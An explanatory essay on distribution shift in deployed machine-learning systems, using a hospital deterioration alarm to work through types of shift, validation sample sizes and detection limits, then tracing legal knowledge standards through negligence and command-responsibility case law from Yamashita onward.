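# What Deployers of Learned Systems Should Be Expected to Know About Distribution Shift

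## Distribution shift, deployers and degrees of knowledge

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a learned system's training data and the cases it handles in use. A learned system, or model, is software whose makers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it. Such systems tend to work well on cases that resemble their training data, but they can fail on others without any outward sign. Hospitals, vehicle operators and armed forces use them for decisions in which an error can injure or kill, and the people who deploy them often do not know what the training data contained. How much deployers can fairly be expected to know is partly a technical question and partly a legal one.

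Suppose a district hospital buys a system that warns nurses when a patient on the ward is likely to deteriorate. The developer trained it on the records of a large teaching hospital in another city and tested it there with good results. At the district hospital, the patients are older, the laboratory uses different machines, and far fewer patients become dangerously ill. Most of the alarms are false. The nurses get used to this, one of them responds late to a correct alarm, and the patient dies. Should the hospital's staff have known only that the two hospitals differed, or also that the difference made the alarms less trustworthy?

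*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive models connected to their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals with such models, 82% had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after installation. But 15% answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy evaluations, and 18% when asked about checks after installation, although the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. About half of the hospitals approached took part, and the researchers weighted the answers to account for those that did not.

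### Three ways for the cases to change

Let x stand for what the system receives about a patient, such as age, pulse and laboratory results, and y for the correct answer, here whether the patient goes on to deteriorate. The training distribution, P(x, y), describes how often each combination of x and y occurs among the cases from which the system learned. The deployment distribution, Q(x, y), describes the same thing for the cases in use. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ; medical papers usually call it dataset shift. Either distribution splits into two factors:

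P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

The first factor describes which patients turn up. The second, the probability of y given x, describes how likely a patient with readings x is to deteriorate, and the model is trained to estimate it.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, so Q(x) differs from P(x), but the relationship between inputs and answer stays the same. The district hospital's older patients are an example. An 85-year-old with a given pulse and temperature runs the same risk in both places, but the developer had few 85-year-olds to learn from, so the model's estimates for them may be poor. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students as its healthy comparison.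 A model could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, so an excellent test score would have been almost no evidence that it worked on real patients.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. It is easier to see when the distribution is split the other way, as P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y), as in University of Pennsylvania lecture notes on *distribution shift*. P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, so sick and healthy patients each look as they did before. This assumption suits medicine because diseases cause symptoms. If half as many patients have pneumonia this month, those who have it still cough. The right risk estimate for a given patient still changes, because a patient with a cough is less likely to have pneumonia when pneumonia is rarer.

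Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) warns that a model that learned the risk of death from COVID-19 patients before vaccination would dangerously overestimate that risk once vaccines were widespread. This is concept shift if the model receives no information about vaccination, because a patient with the same scan and oxygen level has become less likely to die. The pandemic also changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off a sepsis alert, as *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports. The terms are used loosely, and Huang and colleagues call their vaccination example "data shift", so a supplier's assurance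 about one sort of shift or "drift" may not cover what a buyer thinks it covers.

Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. The district hospital has both older patients and fewer emergencies. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses such mixtures mathematically. If the ratio of the deployment distribution to the training distribution is a product of one function of x and one function of y, the change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Even under this assumption, a deployer cannot work out the change from the inputs alone, because different pairs of functions can fit the same inputs. Without any assumption, the change may not be detectable from the inputs at all. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which the inputs stay the same and every correct answer flips. A hospital can count its older patients in an afternoon, but it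 needs cases with known outcomes to learn that the link between readings and outcomes has changed.

Distribution shift can have mundane causes. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They trained models to predict death in hospital on each year's data and tested them on every year. The years fell into two main groups, before and after the hospital moved from one international list of diagnosis codes, with about 13,000 entries, to its successor, with about 68,000. Models performed worse on years from the other group, even though the researchers had first merged both lists into common chapters. The exact boundary is blurred because anonymised admission dates could be off by a year either way. A records department would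 know the date of such a change well in advance, but might not think to tell the people responsible for the model.

It also matters when the difference arises. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) separates drift over time from the mismatch when a model moves to a new setting. A buyer could look for a mismatch of setting before switching the system on, because it exists from the first day, but no check before purchase would have found a new treatment or virus that arrived later.

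### The same alarm at two hospitals

Label shift can cause a lot of harm even when the model and its published test results stay the same. Suppose the alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it sounds for 80% of the patients who will deteriorate, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays silent for 90% of those who will not. At the teaching hospital 10% of patients deteriorate, and at the district hospital 2% do.

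| Per 1,000 patients | Teaching hospital (10%) | District hospital (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients who do not | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

In general, the share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value) is

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

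where prevalence is the proportion of patients who deteriorate. At the teaching hospital a nurse who answers an alarm finds a patient in trouble about every second time, and at the district hospital about one time in seven.

Some familiar measures would hide this. The proportion of patients the system classifies correctly rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%, because most patients are now healthy and the system usually classifies healthy patients correctly. The total number of alarms falls. A manager who looked only at those two figures would conclude that nothing was wrong. For such reasons, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) asks researchers to report predictive values alongside sensitivity and specificity.

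The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, which favors the system in one respect. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of abnormal chest X-rays in which specificity at one fixed setting ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. At a specificity of 0.566, fewer than 4% of the district hospital's alarms would be correct.

Where the fixed figures do hold, the hospital could easily have worked out what it didn't know from two numbers supplied by the developer, its own rate of deterioration and simple arithmetic. Even that rate may take time to establish, however. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a plan to move a bedside model from Boston to a specialist cardiac centre. The event rate in the training data is about 4.4% per five-minute window, but the rate at the new site is unknown, and the plan is to estimate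 it from the first 500 patient-days of use.

### Developer, deployer and operator

The developer is the person or body that trains or supplies the learned system. The deployer uses it in its own activity, as the district hospital does. The operator works with the system's outputs or supervises it while it runs, as the nurse does on the ward. One company can be all three if it trains its own driving software, runs a fleet of cars on it and employs the people who watch over them. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals using predictive models in 2024, 80% had models from the supplier of their electronic records, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had models they had built themselves. Many had more than one kind, so the same hospital may be the developer of one alarm and only the deployer of another.

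The roles matter because distribution shift is a relation between two distributions, and when developer and deployer are separate, often neither can see both. The developer knows what went into the training data but may never have seen the district hospital's patients. The hospital knows its patients and has perhaps read a summary of the training data. The nurse sees one patient at a time and may be the first to notice that an alarm makes no sense. Finlayson and colleagues therefore ask clinicians to flag predictions that clash with their own judgement, and ask the committees that govern a hospital's models to compare the local equipment and population with those each model was built for.

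### From actual knowledge to strict liability

The law has several grades of knowledge, and the lower the grade, the less someone must prove to assign blame. The highest grade is actual knowledge, which means awareness of the fact in question. The hospital's managers have actual knowledge if they have read an audit showing that one alarm in seven is correct. Courts can infer such awareness from circumstances, since few defendants admit to it.

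A person has reason to know when they hold information that would alert a reasonable person to the fact or to the need to inquire. Suppose no audit exists, but nurses have complained for weeks about alarms for patients who are obviously well. The complaints do not prove anything about the model, but they are reason to investigate it. International criminal tribunals have applied a test of this kind to military superiors, requiring information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, according to Amnesty International's brief to the International Criminal Court, *Amicus Curiae Observations on Superior Responsibility* (2009).

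The "should have known" standard goes further and blames a person for failing to get the information. In this version of the case, the hospital receives no complaints either, because it gave its nurses no way to make them, and it never compared alarms with outcomes. Under the previous standard the hospital escapes blame, since no information reached it. Under this one its ignorance is not enough to clear it, and the question is whether a reasonable hospital would have looked. In an ordinary lawsuit, the injured person must prove that it would have. Amnesty International points out that a standard based on notice tacitly assumes a working system for carrying information upwards. Where no such system exists, the standard protects the organisation that neglected to build one.

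Under strict liability, the hospital would have to pay for the harm its alarm system caused, regardless of what the hospital knew or how careful it had been. In practice, this standard is easily confused with "should have known", because after an accident almost any missing fact looks like one that somebody could have found. Amnesty International distinguishes the two by saying that a commander who took sufficient steps to stay informed, and still did not learn of the crimes, should not be convicted. By the same reasoning, a hospital that made reasonable checks and found nothing would not be to blame under "should have known", but would still have to pay under strict liability.

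The degrees of knowledge do not specify which fact the person must know. Most professional buyers have probably heard that models can perform worse in new settings. If that is enough, nearly every deployer already has actual knowledge. If the law instead requires knowing that a particular model fails on a particular kind of patient, hardly any deployer has that knowledge before the first accident.

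### Negligence and command responsibility

Negligence law exists mainly to compensate people injured by others' carelessness. It applies to organisations as well as individuals, so the hospital itself can be the defendant. The Supreme Court of Canada's version, quoted in the UBC Wiki, has four elements: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, the defendant breached the standard of care, the injured person suffered damage, and the breach caused that damage in fact and in law. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, an American teaching outline, puts the burden of proof on the person who sues and gives the usual standard of care as the conduct of a reasonable and prudent person in the same or similar circumstances. Knowledge is relevant through foreseeability, which depends on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated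 a risk of this kind of harm, so a defendant who sincerely had no idea of the risk can still lose.

Command responsibility is a criminal law doctrine that aims to suppress war crimes by holding superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A conviction normally leads to imprisonment. The doctrine applies to individuals, including civilian leaders with effective control over the perpetrators. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the elements in *Command responsibility and failure to act*. The accused must have had authority over the subordinate, known or had grounds on which they should have known of the crime, been able to prevent it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. The wording of the knowledge requirement varies between sources, and the difference matters. The ICRC's statement of customary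 law uses "had reason to know", while the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, uses "should have known" for military commanders in its article on the *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*. The ICRC rules out strict liability under every version.

Command responsibility and negligence law both judge people for harm done through others whom they did not control moment by moment. The Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment in the Čelebići case, reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, bases command responsibility on "the power of the superior to control the acts of his subordinates". That power consists of training, orders, supervision and the ability to stop someone. Negligence law can similarly hold someone responsible for handing a dangerous thing to a person unfit to use it. One such American rule, central to a crane lawsuit published by Justia, covers a supplier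 who "knows or has reason to know" that the user is likely to handle the thing dangerously. The hospital is in a comparable position. It does not calculate the risk scores, but it chose the system, decided where to use it and can switch it off. Any blame must rest on those decisions and on what the hospital knew, or could have found out, when it made them.

The legal consequences of losing a case affect how much ignorance the law can fairly hold against a person. At the conference that drafted the Rome Statute, the United States delegation objected to convicting civilian superiors for negligence alone, which it thought contrary to the usual principles of criminal law. It accepted a negligence standard for military commanders because, as Amnesty International's brief records, a commander was "in charge of an inherently lethal force". By that reasoning, the duty to find out grows with the danger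 of what a person controls, so an army would have to find out more about a learned targeting system than a hospital would about a model that schedules appointments.

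## What testing before use can and cannot reveal

It would be unfair to blame a hospital for not knowing something nobody could have found out, so what the district hospital should have known about its alarm depends on what its staff could have discovered before switching it on. The easiest checks need only documents and routine records, but the more informative ones need data from patients whose outcomes are known, which takes time to collect.

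### Comparing populations and inputs

The hospital can start by comparing the developer's description of the training data with its own patients and equipment. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives a checklist for this that covers differences in scanners and laboratory tests, diagnosis codes, demographics and type of practice. A published paper or the supplier's information sheet usually gives the demographics. In one of the supplement's examples, a model that predicted the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

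Such a comparison covers only what somebody wrote down. The same supplement describes a hip-fracture model that received only X-ray images but still came to depend on the scanner model and the date of the order. In another study it cites, the time a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more informative to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of tests. Two hospitals with identical patients can order blood tests at different hours, and an information sheet is unlikely to mention the difference.

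A two-sample test can detect differences that nobody thought to list. For example, an analyst takes 200 cases from the training data and 200 local ones, and measures how far apart the two groups are. She then shuffles all 400 cases into two random groups many times, measuring the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sets of inputs probably come from different distributions. Images contain too many numbers to compare directly, and *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) got the best results by first compressing the inputs with an already trained classifier.

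The test needs a sample of the developer's inputs, which a buyer may not get, and it needs many local cases. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. When they artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never produced a significant result, while samples of 4,000 did once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might need months to take that many chest X-rays.

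A significant result still does not mean that the model has become worse. In the Ontario data, the test detected the arrival of COVID-19 with some delay, while the AUROC hardly moved. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers inside two X-ray classifiers in directions that have no effect on the final layer, so every output stayed the same. A test on the internal numbers flagged a shift in all six trials, and a test on the outputs flagged none. When they then blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded the images in 30 ways, the test on the internal numbers flagged a shift 97% of the time. But the size of the measured shift predicted the loss of accuracy in the probabilities no better than assuming an average loss. A positive two-sample test is therefore a reason to inquire further, much like the nurses' complaints, but it is far from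 enough to show that the alarm is unsafe.

### Performance lost between hospitals

Good test results from other sites are a weak substitute for local ones. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) converted records of 334,812 intensive-care stays from one Dutch, one Swiss and two American databases into a common format. They trained neural networks on each database to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, and tested every network on all four. Performance usually fell when a network was tested on a database it had not been trained on. In the worst case, the AUROC of a kidney-injury model trained on the Dutch data fell by 0.21 on an American database. Training on several databases at once reduced the losses, but five methods designed to make models more portable brought no consistent gain.

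An unchanged score can also hide a loss. One of their sepsis models had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the database it came from and 0.77 on patients in Boston, so it seemed to transfer well. But a model trained on the Boston patients reached 0.82. The Boston cases were easier to predict, and the imported model failed to take full advantage of that.

Test results from a single site can also make two models look closer in performance than they are. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, trained two versions of a model for predicting death in intensive care at one Boston hospital. The AUROCs were 0.846 and 0.896 on that hospital's most recent patients, but 0.699 and 0.809 on 54,696 stays at 205 other hospitals. They also found that an earlier release of their model had used each patient's total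 length of stay as an input, which isn't known until the patient leaves. A trial run on patients still in care would have exposed the mistake at once, because the field would have been empty.

Even a model that still ranks patients tolerably may need a new alarm threshold. In *Where risk becomes visible*, a study of screening for diabetic kidney disease, the AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.659 at a second site. To keep specificity at 90% there, the threshold would have had to rise from 0.571 to 0.812. A clinic that copied the original threshold would have had more false positives than it expected.

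### How many cases local validation needs

Local validation means testing the system on correctly labelled cases from the deployer's own setting before relying on it. Its precision depends on the number of cases. If the true sensitivity is p and the hospital tests n patients who really deteriorate, the estimate will fall within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

of the truth 95% of the time. For a sensitivity of 80%, 100 such patients give a margin of about 8 percentage points either way, and 25 patients give about 16. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

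Only patients who deteriorate count towards n. The district hospital, where 2% of patients deteriorate, needs about 5,000 patients to get 100 cases, while the teaching hospital would need 1,000. Many hospitals are too small for this. *COMBIO* (2026), which tested a risk score built from routine blood results, could estimate how well the score predicted death at only 112 of 199 American hospitals, because the others fell short of its minimum numbers. For the middle half of those 112 hospitals, the score's AUROC was between 0.674 and 0.725.

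Some of the local figures are much easier to estimate. The same 5,000 patients include 4,900 who do not deteriorate, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within one point. The share of alarms that are correct is easier still, since the hospital only has to follow up the patients who set one off. About 1,750 patients would produce 200 alarms, enough to estimate a share of 14% to within 5 points. So the hospital could have learned fairly quickly that most of its alarms were false, but it would have taken far longer to learn how many deteriorating patients the alarm missed.

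Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. A system that fails on 1% of trials still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 ÷ n, so a vehicle operator that wanted to rule out more than one failure per 10,000 trips would need about 30,000 trips without one. Those trips would also have to resemble future ones, because trips on dry roads don't show how often the vehicle fails in snow.

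Hospitals can collect such cases from old records or by running the system silently, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends both, with the silent run after tests on old records and before bedside use. Hiding the scores matters because a nurse who answers an alarm may prevent the predicted deterioration, which makes a correct alarm look false.

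The labels may be wrong or missing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with outcomes that a hospital learns only if a clinician orders a particular blood test. Patients who seemed well did not get the test, so validating the model only on tested patients measures its performance on a sicker group than it will serve. People also disagree about the correct label. In one set of 650 chest X-rays in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), 136 cases had fluid around the lungs according to the agreed reading of the images, but readers of the written reports found it in 92 or 93. A model's measured sensitivity depends on which reading the hospital treats as correct.

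### Subgroups and stress tests

A system can work badly for one group even when its average performance is good. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, includes an image-reading model whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients while its sensitivity hardly changed. The district hospital therefore has good reason to check its oldest patients separately. But if they make up 25 of its 100 true cases, its estimate for that group can be off by 16 points.

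In a stress test, the tester deliberately changes the inputs, for example by adding noise to an image, and measures how the outputs change, so there is no need to wait for the right patients. The changes have to be realistic to be informative. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) used generated images that show what a chest X-ray would have looked like from a different scanner or a patient of the other sex. Performance changes in these tests correlated at 0.93 with those on real images from the other group, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional alternative. The effects of changing the scanner were easier to predict than those of changing demographics. A stress test also covers only the changes that somebody thought of, so a hospital can use one to estimate how a new scanner might affect its model but could not have used one in 2018 to anticipate the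 effects of COVID-19.

### Models that differ only in use

Two models can get the same test results and behave differently once the cases change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers training starts with, then determine which of these models it produces.

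Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The models performed similarly on cameras in the training data. On a fifth type of camera, which was not in that data, their AUROCs varied more than the smaller number of test images could explain. The effect was larger among 50 versions of an ordinary photo classifier. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on normal photographs and 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated ones.

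A test result therefore applies only to the trained copy that was tested. If the supplier retrains the alarm by the same method on the same data, the old validation does not show how the new copy will perform in new conditions. Neither does a favourable report from another hospital that runs a different copy. The developer could find differences between copies by testing several on unfamiliar cases, but a hospital with one copy could not detect them from its standard test score.

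### Two worlds with the same alarms

Since labels are expensive, a hospital might hope to work out the alarm's accuracy from inputs and outputs alone. Suppose the alarm sounds for 114 patients in 1,000 at the district hospital, as in the earlier example. Now imagine two worlds in which the patients' readings and the alarms at that hospital are the same.

In the first world, a label shift has made deterioration rarer, and in the second, a covariate shift means fewer patients have worrying readings. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the alarm as a stand-in for all the readings. A patient who sets off the alarm in the second world then has the same risk of deterioration as one who sets it off at the teaching hospital.

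| Per 1,000 patients | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 114 | 114 |
| Correct alarms | 16 | 54 |
| Patients who deteriorate without an alarm | 4 | 21 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 14% | 47% |

The inputs and alarms look the same in both worlds, but an alarm is more than three times as likely to be right in one as in the other. Counting the patients who deteriorate, 20 or 75 in 1,000, would tell the two worlds apart, but that requires collecting outcomes. Even that count would not be enough to show how well the alarm works, because in a third world 20 patients also deteriorate but 16 of them never set off an alarm.

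Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved the general result for an analyst who has complete knowledge of the training distribution and of the inputs at the new site. The analyst can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy there only if this knowledge, together with some assumption about the shift, leaves a single possible P(y | x) at the new site. If two remain, some model has a different error rate under each, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which is correct.

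Data from more unlabelled patients do not help, since they only describe the inputs more exactly. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied systems that may return several possible answers when one is too uncertain. They showed that a system that must be reliable in every world compatible with the unlabelled data has to give longer, vaguer lists than it would need if someone knew which world it was in. Enough local labels remove the problem. By their formula, a two-answer system needs at least 42 labelled cases per group to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that it includes the right answer for 90% of the patients in each group. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the system lists "may deteriorate" for everyone. At a prevalence of 2%, collecting 42 cases of deterioration takes about 2,100 patients.

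### Estimating accuracy without labels

Estimating a model's accuracy at a new site requires assumptions, and the estimate is only as reliable as they are. Garg and colleagues use the model's confidence scores. On labelled cases from the original setting, the analyst finds the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the model's known error rate. The share of cases below that threshold at the new site is the estimated error rate there. This works as long as the relationship between confidence and error stays the same. In their experiments the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, and they state that it must fail for some shifts. *Suitability Filter* (2025) turns the same general idea into a yes-or-no test for buyers, who supply unlabelled cases and learn whether the estimated accuracy stays within a chosen margin of the developer's figure.

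The newest methods have reduced the errors, but their estimates are still too inaccurate to settle many questions in a hospital. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) estimates performance separately for each possible answer. On one set of artificially altered photographs, this cut the average error of a confidence-threshold method from 17.1 to 8.5 percentage points. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% directly on 25 labelled true cases would give an average error of about 6 points, without any assumption about the shift. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most errors in the estimated error rate stayed below 0.1. That method relies on the mix of answers in the training data, which would be a poor guide where deterioration is five times rarer than in that data. *Bridging Domain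 Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, general-purpose model and measures how much the two agree. This improved on earlier methods across many datasets, although two models can agree on a wrong answer.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what happens when the assumption is wrong. Their model predicted which customers would leave a music streaming service. They simulated a fall in customers' activity, a database fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of the rows, and both together. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, and gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the current ones. Optimal transport, as they used it, assumes that only the recording has changed, and pairs each current case with a labelled one and uses its label.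 The table gives the average error in estimating the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did very well when its own assumption held and worse than doing nothing when the other held. When both changes occurred, doing nothing was best. Leest and colleagues propose tracking faults in the data pipeline so that analysts can reproduce both kinds of change on labelled cases, which generally improved the estimates. A hospital may already have some of this information, since its records department would know about a faulty laboratory connection. The right correction also depends on the cause. *Automatic dataset shift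 identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a correction designed for a change in how common a disease is can badly damage a model's risk estimates if the real cause is a change in the images.

Another approach is to have the software flag unfamiliar cases instead of scoring them, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. It often works on benchmarks, but a detector learns only from familiar cases, and any finite number of them fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that the task can be impossible even if the two kinds of case never overlap. It becomes possible if there is a minimum distance between them. If the familiar cases also lie within a range of limited size, the number of examples needed for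 any chosen accuracy can be fixed in advance; otherwise it can't. A dog photo sent to a chest X-ray model is probably far enough away to catch, but an image from a slightly different scanner may not be. No such detector would flag a patient whose readings are ordinary but whose risk has changed, because the readings are familiar.

### When nobody outside knows the training data

Suppliers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, often do not disclose what data they used for training. Suppose the district hospital uses such a model to sort referral letters by urgency. The hospital cannot compare the training population with its own, and it has no sample of training inputs for a two-sample test.

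Local validation still works, because it needs only the hospital's own letters and the correct answers. If senior doctors label 300 urgent letters and the model marks all of them as urgent, the model probably misses no more than about 1% of such letters. The hospital could also use the labelled letters in place of the missing training data, and compare next year's letters with this year's. The methods that Leest and colleagues compare need a labelled reference set, but it can come from an earlier period of acceptable performance instead of from the developer.

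The hospital's test cannot show how the model will handle kinds of letter that the test leaves out. A description of the training data might have revealed that the data contained few letters about children, or none in the region's second language. Without that description, the hospital has to guess which kinds of letter to test. The score may also be too high if the supplier trained the model on the test cases, which is a serious worry with published test questions but a small one with recent letters that never left the hospital.

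Full disclosure of the training data would not have answered every question either. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same texts and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions did about equally well on the standard test. But they differed in how they linked occupations with men or women, and the correlation between those links and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A buyer with a complete list of the training texts could not have told which version it had without checking for those links.

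For systems like the district hospital's alarm, the facts sort roughly as follows.

| | Fact | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaply knowable | Differences in age, equipment and diagnosis codes | The developer's description and the hospital's own records |
| | Share of alarms that should be correct if sensitivity and specificity carry over | Two figures from the developer and the local rate of deterioration |
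| | Share of alarms that are correct, to within 5 points | Follow-up of about 200 alarms |
| Knowable at a cost | Whether the inputs differ in ways nobody listed | A sample of training inputs and often thousands of local cases |
| | Sensitivity, to within 8 points | 100 true cases, or about 5,000 patients at 2% prevalence |
| | Sensitivity in one subgroup, to within 8 points | 100 true cases from that subgroup |
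| | That failures are no more common than about 1% | 300 representative trials without a failure |
| | Effect of a foreseen change, such as a new scanner | Realistic stress tests or labelled cases from the new scanner |
| Not knowable in advance | Accuracy after a future change in the link between readings and outcomes | Labelled cases from after the change |
| | Effect of a disease or treatment that does not yet exist | Monitoring after deployment |
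| | How a future retrained version will handle unfamiliar cases | A new test of that version |

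## What commanders must know: the case law from Yamashita to Bemba

A hospital's managers are not necessarily at fault for missing something the hospital could have found out. Criminal courts have faced a similar question since 1945, in trials of commanders who said they did not know what their soldiers were doing. Judges have generally agreed that rank alone does not make a commander guilty, but they have disagreed about whether he must have ignored a warning he had, or can also be guilty because he never looked for one.

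### Yamashita

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines from 9 October 1944 until he surrendered in September 1945. During that time Japanese troops massacred civilians and starved and murdered prisoners across the islands. In Manila they killed more than 8,000 unarmed people within about two weeks in February 1945. According to Justia's summary of the case, American prosecutors charged Yamashita with failing in his duty to control his troops, "permitting them to commit" the atrocities. They did not charge him with ordering any of them.

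Yamashita told the military court in Manila that he had known nothing. He had moved his headquarters out of the city in December 1944, and his communications kept failing. The naval troops whom his lawyers blamed for the killings in Manila had come under his tactical command only in January. The court, made up of officers with no legal training, convicted him on 7 December 1945 and sentenced him to hang.

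The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948) gives the officers' reasons. They thought it absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers had murdered someone. But they said he could be criminally liable if such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to "discover and control" them. Without mentioning what Yamashita knew, they concluded that Japanese troops had committed the crimes, in many cases under their officers' supervision, and that he had failed to provide effective control.

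The US Supreme Court let Yamashita's conviction stand in February 1946. In his dissent, Justice Wiley Rutledge objected that the findings fitted two different offences: knowingly letting the crimes continue, and negligently failing to discover them. He thought such ambiguity had no place in a capital case. Yamashita's lawyers had made a similar complaint in their plea for clemency, arguing that the trial court's own findings showed him guilty at worst of ordinary negligence and that the court had created a new crime. The army rejected the plea and hanged him later that month.

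Parks (1973) defends the conviction in *World War II Trials*, arguing that the evidence refuted Yamashita's denial. The killings followed written orders and a common pattern, and his headquarters could communicate with Manila until June 1945. One of his generals admitted sending him frequent reports. His legal officer testified that he told Yamashita there was no time to properly try a large group of suspected guerrillas, and that Yamashita nodded. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal later heard much of the same evidence against Yamashita's chief of staff, Akira Muto, and called his claim of ignorance "wholly incredible".

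Some of the other evidence was much weaker. Two witnesses linked Yamashita to an order to kill Filipinos, but both were in American custody as suspected collaborators. One said he overheard the conversation as a 12-year-old boy interpreted it, and the boy denied this in court.

Even if Parks is right about the evidence, the court in Manila did not make that finding. The army lawyer who reviewed its verdict wrote that Yamashita "knew or had the means to know", which leaves Rutledge's question open. In *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility*, Fellmeth and Crawford (2022) read the judgment as attributing knowledge to Yamashita because the crimes were so open, systematic and close to him. They think its emphasis on a commander's duties fits a "reason to know" standard better than one of actual knowledge. The officers could have reached the same verdict under several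 standards, so the case is poor authority for any exact one.

### Nuremberg, Tokyo and My Lai

American tribunals at Nuremberg were more explicit about knowledge. In the Hostage case, the defendants were German generals whose troops had shot civilians in the occupied Balkans in reprisal for partisan attacks. The tribunal convicted eight of the ten remaining defendants in February 1948, according to the official record in Legal Tools. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) summarises the tribunal's holding that a commander cannot usually deny knowing what is in reports made specially for his benefit. Failing to read such a report was therefore usually no excuse, but this rule applied only if someone had written one.

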